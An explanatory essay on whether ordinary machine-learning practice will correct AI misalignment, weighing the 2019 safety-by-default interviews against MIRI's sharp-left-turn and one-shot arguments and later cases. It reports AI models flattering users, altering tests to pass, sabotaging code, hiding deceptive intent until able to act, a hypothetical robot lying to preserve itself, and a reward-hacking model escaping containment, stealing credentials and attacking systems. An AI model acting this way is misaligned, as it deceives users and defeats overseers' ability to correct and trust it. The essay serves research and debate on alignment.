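# Will ordinary machine-learning practice fix AI alignment problems as they arise?

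## What did Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave argue in 2019?

In AI research, alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Misalignment is the failure to do so, and some researchers fear that a very capable misaligned system could kill everyone or take control of the future from humans. Others think ordinary engineering will probably prevent that. AI developers already build a system, see how it fails, change it and try again. Proponents of this view argue that if developers keep doing so as systems become more capable, they will correct misalignment along with other faults, and a special effort by people worried about extinction will be unnecessary. This position is called safety by default.

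Its best-known critics work at or near the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organisation in Berkeley, California, that has studied the dangers of very capable AI since the 2000s. They regard alignment as a one-shot problem, meaning that the first real failure would leave no survivors to learn from it.

In 2019 AI Impacts, a group that researches how advanced AI might develop, interviewed several thinkers who were more hopeful. In *Interviews on plausibility of AI safety by default*, AI Impacts says the purpose was to explore arguments for expecting advanced AI to be safe by default. It spoke to Rohin Shah on 6 August and Adam Gleave on 27 August. Both were PhD students doing safety research at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley.

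### Shah's reasons

Shah relied most on the claim that AI will improve gradually. He meant that there would be no large jump in capability between one system and the next, but he warned in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* that progress could still be fast in calendar time. He imagined a system with twice a human's ability, then one with three times, then four. On that path, AI systems should fail in survivable ways before they can fail in ways that kill everyone, and developers can learn from the survivable failures.

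A failure of that kind is a warning sign. In his newsletter some months later, Shah discussed the interviews and imagined an elder-care robot that, to preserve its own existence, reports that all its patients are fine, until one dies and someone discovers why. He also thought that any AI system that caused extinction would almost certainly have to deceive people first, and he would have been very surprised if nobody had caught an earlier, harmless attempt at deception. MIRI researchers dispute this.

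Shah's argument requires developers to correct problems as well as notice them. He knew that others expected developers to apply a surface fix, which removes the visible symptom and leaves the cause in place, and he offered fairness as a counterexample. People noticed that AI systems treated some groups worse than others, and a great deal of research followed. Companies kept deploying the systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was right for society because the benefits outweighed the harm.

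This is rather thin evidence, because fairness research shows that the field pays attention once someone points out a fault, not that it repairs the fault. Shah agreed that nobody considers fairness solved. He argued that people work harder on a problem the worse it would be and the more clearly it exists. Unfairness clearly existed, but he thought it was not that bad. Misalignment had not yet clearly appeared, but he expected developers to take it seriously once it did, because it would be very bad.

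Shah also thought AI companies had a selfish reason to be careful. A country can drop a nuclear bomb on an enemy without destroying itself, but a company that deploys a murderous AI system would be among the victims. Racing a little faster therefore brings a little more power but also a little more risk of extinction, which is a bad trade for everyone in the race. He would worry more if the competitors disagreed about whether the danger was real, or if a small lead could bring decisive control over everyone else. In the discussion under the newsletter, he added that talks with governance researchers over the previous week had made him less optimistic about races, though he remained broadly hopeful.

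Shah's second reason, which he called a lot sketchier, was that stronger systems would become easier to interpret. A program that learns from a narrow set of images can succeed using odd cues that are useless elsewhere. Shah mentioned an image classifier with a detector for what looked like lemon tennis balls. A system that has to handle much more of the world should learn the concepts people use, such as objects, causes, three-dimensional space and perhaps deception, because those concepts are useful. Researchers could already look for such concepts by finding the image that most strongly activates a given unit in a network, and Shah expected this sort of inspection to get easier. He granted that systems would eventually move on to concepts alien to humans, but he hoped that systems perhaps ten times as intelligent as people would still be interpretable and could help with their successors.

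One critic replied that there are many useful sets of concepts for describing the world, and that an AI system need not use the human set at any stage. Shah answered that early systems would have to deal with people, and so would need even a concept like betrayal. But he accepted a colleague's objection that finding a unit that detects deception would not reveal whether the system itself intends to deceive, since a harmless system needs the concept too.

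The third reason concerned the kind of system assumed in many of the classic arguments for AI risk. Its goal is separate from its general intelligence, so it would use all of that intelligence to pursue even a slightly wrong goal. Shah thought that training produces a messier system, which follows a collection of habits that tended to earn reward without working out what would earn the most.

Shah also gave about a 70% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's) would be an inner optimiser, if it arrived within two decades by roughly the methods of 2019. An inner optimiser, or mesa-optimiser, is a trained model that itself conducts a search. For example, a program might search through other programs for one that plays noughts and crosses well. At first it finds players that follow simple rules, such as taking the centre square or blocking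 an opponent who has two in a row. Eventually it finds an inner optimiser, a player that searches every possible continuation of the game before each move. The worry is that the goal of a model's search may differ from the goal its developers trained it on, so Shah's prediction may seem to conflict with the view just described.

Shah still expected an AI system's goals and intelligence to be intertwined, as they are in people. Humans seek power and resources only inconsistently, and others can persuade them to want different things. A colleague drew the opposite lesson, arguing that if goals and intelligence were cleanly separated, developers could at least replace a bad goal with a better one. Shah said his own point mostly lowered his confidence in the existing arguments for danger and gave him no positive argument for safety.

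### The 90% figure

The interviewers asked Shah how likely things were to go well by default, without extra safety research by people like himself. He said 80 to 90%, then settled on 90, though he protested that it sounded too confident. AI Impacts narrowed this to a roughly 90% chance that, without additional intervention from longtermists, advanced AI will not cause human extinction "by adversarially optimizing against humans". Shah later called this the best version of the statement. Longtermists are people who give priority to the far future, and they included many of those working on AI risk in 2019. In imagining their absence, Shah assumed that existing safety work would survive and that conscientious AI researchers would carry on.

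He used "adversarial optimisation" to mean that an AI system is trying to accomplish one thing, humans want another, and the two conflict. His estimate therefore doesn't cover deliberate misuse of AI or a future in which AI serves the values of only some groups of people. It also didn't take into account other researchers' opinions, which might have changed it.

Shah later said his estimate might have been 80% or 95% at another time of day or if the question had been worded slightly differently, though he doubted he would have said 70% or 99%. A reader of the newsletter described a world in which everyone adopts an alignment method with a deep flaw that developers can only patch, and failures pile up within a couple of years. Shah called this plausible and said such cases were why he had not said 95% or 99%.

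Shah considered any chance of extinction above 1% unacceptable, which is why he worked on alignment. His estimate was 10% without work by longtermists. He guessed that their work might halve the risk to about 5%, but called this second number even more made up than the first. After thinking more about capability jumps, he said he would add perhaps five percentage points to the estimate without longtermists and four to the estimate with them, raising them to about 15% and 9%.

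That revision matters because much of Shah's optimism depended on progress being gradual. When asked in 2019 about AI jumping from below human level to far beyond it within a week, he put the chance of doom at 70% or maybe more, though he said he endorsed this figure even less than his others. If the overall risk is 10% and the risk given a jump is 70%, the chance of a jump can be at most about one in seven. Anyone who thinks a jump is more likely than that can't accept Shah's 90% figure, even if they agree with everything else he said.

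### Gleave's position

Gleave differed from Shah in spreading his belief over several possibilities, which he described in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*. He gave about 10% to a world in which alignment is as hard as MIRI says: any system not designed from mathematical principles is unsafe, its faults appear only once it is clever enough to do harm, and it actively deceives its makers. He admitted that this was a bit of a caricature. He thought there was probably nothing anyone could do in that world. He gave another 20 to 30% to a world in which developers solve the problem by default unless they are completely careless. He gave the remaining 60 to 70% to cases in between, where safety research might change the outcome.

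The interviewers also asked him how much each consideration contributed to his relative optimism. The weights he gave in the interview differ slightly from those in the published summary.

| Reason for optimism | Summary | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The usual arguments for AI risk are unconvincing | 40% | 40% |
| AI researchers will solve the problem in the course of their work | 20% | 20% |
| They will take more interest as the danger comes nearer | 20% | 15–20% |
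| The MIRI version of the problem is unlikely | 10% | 10% |
| Better AI techniques will make the problem easier | 10% | 5% |

Gleave was optimistic mainly because he doubted the case for danger, and secondarily because he trusted developers. He didn't think "everyone dies" followed directly from "this system is superintelligent". He argued that a hostile system would have to outwit all of humanity working together, and that it would start without property or legal rights, against opponents who knew how it worked. He could still imagine it winning, for instance if civilisation turned out to be much more fragile than people assume.

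He also thought sudden jumps in AI progress were very unlikely. AI had advanced through accumulated tricks and computing power. Rich companies were already spending billions on computing power, so he saw no large untapped supply that could suddenly become available. Whoever trained an impressive system would probably have trained one almost as good beforehand.

Gleave trusted developers to work on alignment problems because they had commercial reasons to do so. Researchers had found that for many tasks they could not write down a precise measure of success, so they had turned to imitation learning, in which a system learns by copying people. They wanted working products, but their work also bears on how to tell an AI system what humans want. He expected researchers to solve broader versions of such problems as AI advanced.

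But in the same interview, Gleave complained that the field neglected reliability and had become almost obsessed with flashy results, at the expense of rigorous science and engineering. Headline-making game-playing systems such as AlphaGo and OpenAI Five still failed in surprising ways. Aircraft engineers focus on safety but still have accidents with early designs. He thought AI researchers lacked that focus, and he doubted they would acquire it until outside or commercial pressure forced them to. His optimism about developers therefore depended partly on expecting them to change.

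Gleave's answers also seem hard to reconcile. He called himself "reasonably optimistic" that things would work out okay even without a safety community. But when the interviewers later asked how likely advanced AI was to pose "a significant risk of harm" without a separate safety movement, he said 60 to 70%, assuming someone builds it. He thought such a movement might lower the figure to 30 or 40% in a middling case and 10 or 20% in the best case.

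The most likely explanation is that Gleave was estimating the chance that AI would pose a significant risk, which can be high even if AI will probably turn out fine. If he saw a 65% chance that AI would carry, say, a one-in-five risk of disaster, the overall risk would be 13%, and "reasonably optimistic" would be a fair description. He may instead have meant that harm itself was 60 to 70% likely, but then much of that harm would have to fall well short of catastrophe to fit his optimism. He did not say which. Either way, his 60 to 70% does not measure the same thing as Shah's 10%, because the interviewers had asked Shah about things going well and he had answered with extinction in mind.

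### The other interviews and the dispute with MIRI

Paul Christiano was then working on alignment at OpenAI (Bergal, 2019, *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*). He estimated that misalignment made the future about 10% worse in expectation. This figure measures lost value, which is again different from the chance of extinction. He was hopeful because of what he called saving throws: there may be no real problem, modest effort may deal with it, theorists may solve it on paper first, or people may decline to build the dangerous system. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he described a common attitude in machine learning, that some problems will come up and developers will probably solve them. He thought that whether this attitude is sound was probably the most important question dividing optimists and pessimists.

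The economist Robin Hanson went further than the others. He thought AI was at least a century away and that most innovation comes in many small pieces, so concrete signs of problems would appear before it was too late. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he compared early safety work to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war.

In April 2020, Asya Bergal, who had conducted many of the interviews, summarized them in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal 2020). She identified two main disagreements between the optimists and MIRI researchers. MIRI researchers generally expected human-level AI to arrive fast and perhaps in a jump, while everyone she had interviewed expected no jump. MIRI researchers also thought developers would have incentives to "hack around" problems and redeploy, while the optimists expected developers to actually fix them.

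Bergal also noticed that little of the optimism depended on technical knowledge. An economist or a sociologist might be better able than a safety researcher to say whether companies stop to repair a faulty product. She suggested looking at recent cases in which people in machine learning had corrected faults against their short-term financial interest. The interviewees had not done this research. Several of them disagreed with MIRI but told her they did not understand its reasons well.

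### What would have changed their minds

Shah said that case studies of how people handled earlier technologies, or analyses of how AI researchers deal with problems now, could change his opinion on whether the field would correct its own failures. He later wrote that an unprincipled fix in an academic paper would barely change his view, because its inventors would probably not recommend relying on it. A company deploying such a fix would be stronger evidence, if shutting the system down would have been the better decision. MIRI's reasons for expecting fast progress might also change his mind, if someone explained them. He could not think of any plausible evidence that would convince him that an AI system would turn on people without having tried to deceive them earlier.

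Gleave's list was longer. He would be more reassured if more researchers took up safety problems of their own accord, or if there were signs that AGI was further off, which would leave more time to diagnose faults. He thought deep learning, the method behind most AI advances at the time, was slowing down, and he gave only a 10 to 20% chance that small variations on existing techniques would lead to AGI. An arms race between the United States and China would worry him, and he already disliked what he saw between the two countries. A major AI catastrophe would raise his estimate of the technical danger, though it would also draw more attention to the problem.

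Gleave said he would worry most about the technical problem if someone demonstrated an inner optimiser, which nobody had yet done. That would suggest to him that the default outcome was bad unless people worked very hard to prevent it. He admitted that this might be unfair to ask for, because the people who worried about inner optimisers expected them to become a problem only in very advanced systems, so he might be waiting for evidence that no one could provide.

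## Why do MIRI researchers expect learning from failure to break down?

Since the 2019 interviews, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, now its president, have given two separate arguments for pessimism, which people often conflate. The first is that AI abilities will at some point improve much faster than alignment, perhaps so suddenly that developers have no intermediate systems to learn from. The second is that developers can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to take over, and the methods must then work on the first system strong enough to do so. This one-shot argument does not assume a sudden jump in abilities, so people who expect gradual progress still have to answer it.

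### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicted a "sharp left turn", the point at which AI systems start to work well in domains far from anything in their training. These include domains that would let them reshape the world as humans have and chimpanzees have not. He expected the systems' alignment to fail at that point.

He argues that a system that learns to solve many different problems will pick up ways of thinking that help with all of them, such as testing a hypothesis or planning around an obstacle. It can then use them on problems it has never seen. Training also corrects errors in this thinking, he says, because a system with false beliefs makes wrong predictions and loses reward for them.

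Training does not correct goals in the same way. A system that behaves well throughout training may have the goal its developers intended, or a different goal that called for the same behaviour in every situation they tried. Either goal earns the same reward. Once the system's abilities take it into situations unlike those in training, the two goals can call for very different actions, and by then the system is also good at achieving its goal. Soares drew this contrast in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, a written conversation from November 2021 that MIRI published the following year. He argued that useful patterns of thought are present in the problems themselves, but human values are not, and that those values have no simple boundary.

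MIRI's main precedent is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and for a long time human desires served that end fairly well. But humans never acquired a desire to maximise descendants, and their abilities eventually went far beyond what their ancestral environment had required, allowing them to build Moon rockets and invent contraception. Yudkowsky points out that human desires stopped serving natural selection's end late and quickly. Farming did not cause this change, but a later burst of technology upset many things at once. He similarly expects a sharp gain in AI ability to break many safeguards at about the same time. This is only one precedent, though, and natural selection had no engineers watching the results and adjusting the process.

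Shah agreed that good behaviour might not carry over to new domains, but he saw no strong reason to expect it to fail. Yudkowsky would rightly reject the claim that a robot which had learned to drive only blue cars must be bad at driving red ones. Shah also thought that internet text contained a lot of human values. An advanced system would already know the concepts people use, so training might only have to connect its behaviour to the right ones. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review of the debate, also presents the case, opposite to Soares's, that alignment generalises further than abilities do. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy AI systems will have and how closely people will supervise them, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

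Soares's claim is mainly about why an AI's goals stop matching what its developers intended as its abilities grow, which could in principle happen slowly. But if it happens suddenly, the developers won't have the intermediate systems that Shah's optimism depended on.

Shah's own numbers can illustrate how much this matters. Take his 70% chance of doom given a jump, and the five percentage points he later added to his 10% estimate to allow for jumps. Suppose that 10% is the risk without a jump and that *p* is the probability of one. Then:

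*p* × (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.05

This makes *p* about 8%, a figure inferred from rough numbers rather than given by Shah. Someone who accepts the other numbers but thinks a jump is 50% likely would put the overall risk at 40%. If they rule out a jump, the risk goes back to 10%, and the one-shot argument is a reason to think even that is too low.

### The one-shot argument

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run a system so capable that it would kill everyone if it were misaligned. He thought people could solve the problem with unlimited retries, and would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked, but nobody can retry after a failure that kills everyone.

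Yudkowsky and Soares developed this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and in an online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*. "Before" is the period in which an AI system can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals. "After" is the period in which it could kill everyone if it preferred to. Developers have to do their alignment work Before, and it has to keep working After.

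They compare this to choosing a dictator. Suppose you are considering making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country, and you first make him mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up or refuse him the job, so you learn little from his good behaviour about what he would do with an army.

Developers could try to test how an AI system would behave by tricking it into believing that it could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this tests only systems gullible enough to fall for it, and that being told about a weapon differs from building one and understanding it in detail. Developers might instead read a system's internal states and predict what it would do with a real opportunity. That prediction would depend on a theory of how AI minds work and how they change as they become more capable,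 and the theory's first real test would be on a system that could actually take over. A scheme in which several superintelligences police each other would also have to work the first time.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, objected in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) that this picture is too binary. He wrote that AI abilities have so far grown continuously, with different skills passing human level at different times. He expected many accidents of increasing size before any system could kill everyone, and therefore more than one chance to get things right. Yudkowsky replied in a comment on the review: "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them."

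Suppose developers build a hundred models, each slightly more capable than the last, and the eightieth is the first that could take over. They can study the first seventy-nine and repair every fault they find, but they will not have seen a model with a real chance of taking over. If the eightieth does take over, they cannot repeat the test. They may not even know which model is the first that could take over.

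Reviewers of the book disagreed about whether its argument depends on a sudden jump in AI capabilities, as Zvi Mowshowitz described in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Clara Collier of *Asterisk* magazine and the philosopher William MacAskill thought it did, and Collier argued that slow, continuous progress would give people several chances to get alignment right. Mowshowitz and Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, thought it did not. Mowshowitz added that even the progress people now call slow is fast enough to leave effectively one chance, though with many clear warnings beforehand.

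Mowshowitz and Harms are right that no step in the Before and After argument depends on speed, but speed still affects how worrying the argument is. If developers build many models below the threshold, the last safe one may be very similar to the first dangerous one. They would have to generalise much further if capabilities jumped past the threshold.

The argument also helps explain why MIRI researchers are unimpressed by safety methods that mostly work. Suppose the first dangerous system is safe only if ten separate fixes all work. If each is 95% reliable and they fail independently, the chance that all ten work is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 99% reliability, it is about 90%. In ordinary engineering, developers would repair whichever fix failed and try again.

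The calculation makes the strong assumption that the fixes fail independently. If they tend to hold or fail together, the chance that all ten hold rises, to as much as 95% in the first case. But a common cause could also weaken every fix at once. Developers would have measured the 95% on weaker systems, and if each fix's chance of holding fell to 50% when systems gained dangerous abilities, the chance that all ten hold would be about one in a thousand. The calculation also assumes that every fix is necessary. If any one of them would be enough, ten independent fixes would almost never all fail, and the main danger would be a common cause that defeated them all.

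### Would deception show itself early?

Shah's 2019 optimism relied on developers catching deception while it was still harmless. MIRI researchers reply that a misaligned system may have no reason to reveal itself early. If it understands that developers will retrain it for misbehaving, good behaviour is the best way for it to keep its goals until it can act on them. Developers would then see a record of good behaviour whether the system was safe or was dangerous and waiting to act.

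Yudkowsky extended this argument to the many alignment problems besides deception that he expects in very capable systems. If deception appears about midway through the sequence of problems, around half of the others will first appear in systems that may already be hiding their faults.

The optimists answer that the ability to deceive must itself develop. The essay *Continuity Assumptions* lists "proto-deceptive systems which are bad at deception" among the intermediate systems that gradual progress should produce. Barak similarly argued that for Bob's plan to work, successive versions of Bob would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. He also doubted that a model would care only about taking over the world, identify with its successors, and wait several generations for one of them to act.

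Another commenter under Barak's review described a case in which studying deceptive models early would still fail. Suppose models above some level of ability can reliably hide their intentions, AI systems can take over only at a much higher level, and the deceptive models are willing to wait for each other. Researchers could then study only the deceptive models below the first level, which might be a poor guide to the rest because they are bad at hiding.

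Even if Shah's prediction comes true, catching an AI that lies clumsily helps only if developers then remove its reason for lying. Yudkowsky argued that training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts partly makes its thoughts better and partly makes its bad thoughts harder to detect. If so, developers who respond to an early warning sign by training against it could make the next one harder to see.

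Yudkowsky thought developers could recognise a warning sign and still be unable to fix the problem. When Shah asked him for a concrete story, he imagined Google DeepMind researchers scaling up a game-playing system until it began visibly trying to manipulate people. In his story, the researchers recognise the warning sign and know that a surface fix would be lethal, but they have no real fix. Meanwhile, AI is getting easier for everyone else to build, so they can only wait for somebody else to destroy the world. Shah agreed that this would follow if alignment were as hard as Yudkowsky believed and nobody had already arranged to stop the race to build AI.

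### What Shah and Yudkowsky settled

Shah separated two meanings of having to succeed on the first try. The first is that people will die if they build a superintelligence they cannot control and have failed to align, which he called clearly true. The second is that people can learn almost nothing about that situation from experience with weaker, controllable systems. Shah mostly rejected this, but he thought it would explain much of MIRI's confidence in doom if Yudkowsky and Soares believed it.

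He suggested three possible reasons for believing it. Weaker systems might respond well to alignment methods only because they lack some core of general intelligence, or only because they are pretending to cooperate until they can act otherwise. Progress might also be so fast that nobody has time to study the last safe systems.

Yudkowsky replied that people do learn something from early failures. In the 1950s, the researchers of the Dartmouth project hoped to make major advances in AI over one summer. When they failed, they learned that the problem was harder than they had hoped, but not how to build AI the following year. Shah and Yudkowsky therefore agree that people can learn from failures, but disagree about whether developers can learn enough, soon enough, to find a method that works.

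They also agreed that plans powerful enough to change the world require a system that reasons from goals and finds ways around obstacles, and that such a system could cause a catastrophe if its goals were bad.

Much of the conversation was about corrigibility, which Yudkowsky defined as whatever would prevent a system from wanting to kill its makers after they had built it slightly wrong. A corrigible system would let its developers correct it or shut it down. Since they could survive their mistakes, alignment would largely become an ordinary engineering problem again. Soares said MIRI had tried and failed to show that corrigibility only seems to conflict with pursuing goals effectively.

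Shah pointed to a design in which the AI system is unsure what people want, so it asks questions and avoids irreversible actions. He conceded that such a system would eventually stop accepting correction, so it would not help people survive a mistake in the design. But he didn't see why it wouldn't have learned what people wanted by then. Yudkowsky answered that nobody knows how to set up the system's initial assumptions so that it ends up with the right goal. By the end they agreed that a system that learns what to pursue is possible in principle, but still disagreed about how likely developers were to build one that learns the right thing.

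They did not settle why a system's goals would be bad in the first place. Shah complained that the answers he got were often circular, because they described what a powerful system would do given a bad goal. Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer in a follow-up, arguing that training, like evolution, tends to produce goals that match the intended objective in the training environment but may differ from it elsewhere. He added that even a system that learned its training signal exactly would be dangerous, because the signal comes from people who make predictable errors. The system would learn that it can earn high ratings by manipulating the people who give them, or by taking control of the rating process.

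The published exchange ends without a reply from Shah to this. Earlier, he had said he could agree that developers would have to solve many of the problems MIRI raised to *guarantee* safety, but he did not see why failing to solve them would mean near-certain death. Yudkowsky thought people were underestimating how badly first attempts go. He expected powerful AI to be like a rocket, which explodes unless its engineers control every part of it. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher who had debated Yudkowsky in the same series, said the debate had moved him about 15% of the way towards Yudkowsky's position, mostly because of arguments about how hard it would be for people to coordinate.

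### How much would carry over?

In December 2025 Shah conceded that safety methods must still generalise from AI systems that could not take over to systems that could. Optimists therefore have to explain why the methods will probably generalise this way.

One argument for learning from failure is that early failures can reveal causes as well as symptoms, because developers can look inside a faulty model and find out what produced the fault. Shah suggested using AI assistants to label parts of a neural network in understandable terms, or to search for inputs that make a model behave badly. Developers could then train the model on those inputs or use them to test other safety methods. Yudkowsky had similar ideas and guessed that about 5% of them would work. He thought better inspection would mostly give people stronger evidence that their systems were planning to kill them, without giving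 them a way to stop the systems. The history of AI partly supports both views, since researchers did eventually learn from failures like Dartmouth, but it took decades and a great many attempts.

Optimists also expect the first dangerous systems to resemble the ones just before them. One commenter compared this to building a machine in America and taking it to Australia, where it usually still works. Barak thought that developers would apply the lessons of each generation to the next, and would never face a jump from today's failures straight to takeover. He did not believe that an alignment technique could work one day and completely fail after one more training run. People would also have their own AI systems to help with defence and research. He accepted that superintelligence might need a completely different approach from current AI, but saw that as a reason to expect it later.

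A critic replied that Barak still had to show that methods that solve other problems would also work for the problem of a system that can win. Similarity between generations is much more reassuring if the earlier models behaved well because of their goals than if they were too weak to gain anything by misbehaving.

It therefore matters whether AI systems will have long-range goals at all. Optimists argue that training on short tasks need not produce them. A model rewarded for finishing a task within an hour gets no extra reward for caring about the world ten years later, and without that concern it has no reason to behave well now in order to seize power later. In the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky gave a reason to doubt that short tasks offer much protection. Even a model that only predicts text might acquire many small goals that help it predict well, and these could combine into a larger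 goal as the model became more capable. It could then keep predicting well as long as it expected people to check the results. He presented this as a possibility and did not show that it was likely.

The reply based on short tasks also works only if developers keep training mainly on short tasks. But Barak himself expects AI agents to progress from work that takes minutes to work that takes months, and eventually to manage teams of other agents.

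## When alignment problems have appeared, have developers fixed them?

Shah suggested in 2019, citing fairness as an example, that researchers respond once a problem is obvious. A colleague identified only as DF, who discussed the interview with him afterwards, worried that people might notice deception early but wrongly believe they had fixed it. Shah replied that after a few failures they would at least know to expect it. DF answered that the AI would be getting smarter in the meantime, and that if a real fix took much longer than a partial one, one person in charge of a large team could cause the damage by deploying too soon. Shah thought shareholders, governments, public opinion and the rest of the team would restrain such a person. He didn't think this ruled out DF's scenario, but he suspected that he and DF might not disagree much about how likely it was.

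Judging who was right requires telling a repair from a surface fix. Developers have repaired a fault if they understand its cause, their change also works in situations unlike the ones they trained and tested on, and the fault does not return in later models. A better score on the test that first revealed the fault is weak evidence for any of these conditions, because a surface fix would also improve the score.

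### Sycophancy in ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April staff could see something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. On Monday they began restoring the previous version.

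OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. Later that week, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained more fully that the update had combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change rewarded the model when users clicked thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

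OpenAI had some warning. Its staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers had demonstrated the problem in language models in 2023 (Gleave, *AI in 2025*, 2025). Some of its expert testers reported that the update "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and the users who tried the update liked it, so the company released it. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future launches over bad behaviour even when the other measurements looked good.

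Going back to an old model removes a fault without repairing it. With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI tried to reduce sycophancy by scoring the model's answers for it and using the score as a reward in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of test conversations fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers from the fast model were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones, which suggests that the change also worked outside the test set. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o, not the version it had withdrawn, so these improvements are in addition to those from undoing the bad update.

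*GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, objects that a model trained against sycophancy may learn to flatter people without their noticing, which would be more dangerous. It grants that GPT-4o's flattery was so blatant that making it subtler was a large improvement in the short term. OpenAI's figures can't rule out unnoticed flattery, because they count only the sycophancy that its graders recognise.

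Customers also made the old model hard to remove. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back because some paying users preferred its warmth and wanted more time to switch. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. By then, Futurism reported, OpenAI faced a series of lawsuits over GPT-4o, several of them alleging wrongful death. OpenAI had therefore kept offering the model for about six months after measuring it as nearly three times as sycophantic as its replacement.

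Sycophancy has persisted. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) measured how far six models' agreement shifted when a user's wording leaned one way or the other. The models agreed more when the user sounded more certain. Telling them not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. The shift fell close to zero when the models were asked to consider what they would have answered if the user had assumed the opposite, and they still responded to real evidence.

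Related behaviour has also got worse at times. *GPT-5.6* (OpenAI, 2026) describes tests of the company's August 2026 models in long simulated conversations designed to provoke bad answers. On self-harm, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages complied with OpenAI's policy, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced, although OpenAI saw no such decline in its tests with real users. Overall, OpenAI found a plausible cause for the 2025 failure and greatly reduced sycophancy in the next model. This fixed much of the problem, but OpenAI has to keep checking that the improvement lasts.

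### Reward hacking

Rewarding a model for thumbs-up ratings went wrong because users can like a bad answer. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the training signal without doing the intended task. Similarly, a coding agent might alter the tests that check its program instead of making the program work. Gleave wrote in December 2025 that engineering teams still often ran into reward hacking, despite significant effort by AI companies to eliminate it.

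He also described a study that Anthropic researchers had published a few weeks earlier. A model trained on the company's own coding tasks learned to reward hack, which apparently led it to misbehave much more widely. When working as a coding agent, for example, it sabotaged code to make future reward hacking easier.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, discussed this finding in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* and named inoculation prompting as one way to mitigate it. Developers using this method ask for the bad behaviour during training. Without it, a model asked for a correct program might earn a reward by cheating on the tests, and training would strengthen its tendency to cheat people who want honest work. If the prompt instead tells the model to hard-code answers that pass the tests, the same cheating follows instructions, so the model has less reason to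 become dishonest in general. The developers leave that instruction out when they deploy the model.

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour developers want to prevent. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues tested the method in four settings where the training examples contained bad behaviour. The models picked up less of it and still learned most of the useful skills. They report that the method can reduce both reward hacking and sycophancy, and that the best instructions tend to be those that most reliably produce the bad behaviour in the model before this training. Another team, in a separate 2025 paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, used three narrow sets of training data that normally make a model misbehave broadly. Adding the single instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training almost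 completely prevented the broad misbehaviour, though the model still learned the narrow behaviour in the data.

Inoculation therefore limits what a model learns from cheating but does not remove the tasks that reward cheating. The second team also left a full explanation of why inoculation works to future research.

Researchers also don't fully understand when reward hacking spreads to other kinds of misalignment, so they don't yet understand its cause very well. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model learned a wide range of cheating strategies but showed basically no other misalignment. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports inconsistent results.

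*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) tested what might happen if Anthropic did not put significant effort into preventing reward hacking. The researchers trained a large model in 80 of the company's training environments that they knew were open to cheating. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, broke out of the closed environment meant to contain it, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. The original model never made such attacks. But Hacker-Opus seemed aligned whenever there was no clear grader to satisfy, and the researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research.

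The year before this result, Hubinger had argued that developers had so far met only the easy version of the problem, because misaligned models openly wrote down their bad reasoning and researchers could easily construct scenarios that exposed them. The result complicates that argument, because he and the other researchers who trained Hacker-Opus found it very hard to tell from ordinary behavioural tests that the model was misaligned. Their cybersecurity simulations did expose it, so people who knew where to look could still find the fault.

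The researchers wrote that the industry has no general solution to reward hacking. They recommended searching training environments for loopholes, monitoring models during training, and using inoculation to limit the damage from any reward hacking that remains. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (September 2026) concludes that AI agents still often cheat, sometimes while mentioning in their reasoning the instruction not to. MIRI has an interest in this conclusion, but Anthropic's researchers say much the same. Developers have found a promising way to limit the damage from reward hacking, but they have not fixed it.

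### Covert actions and blackmail

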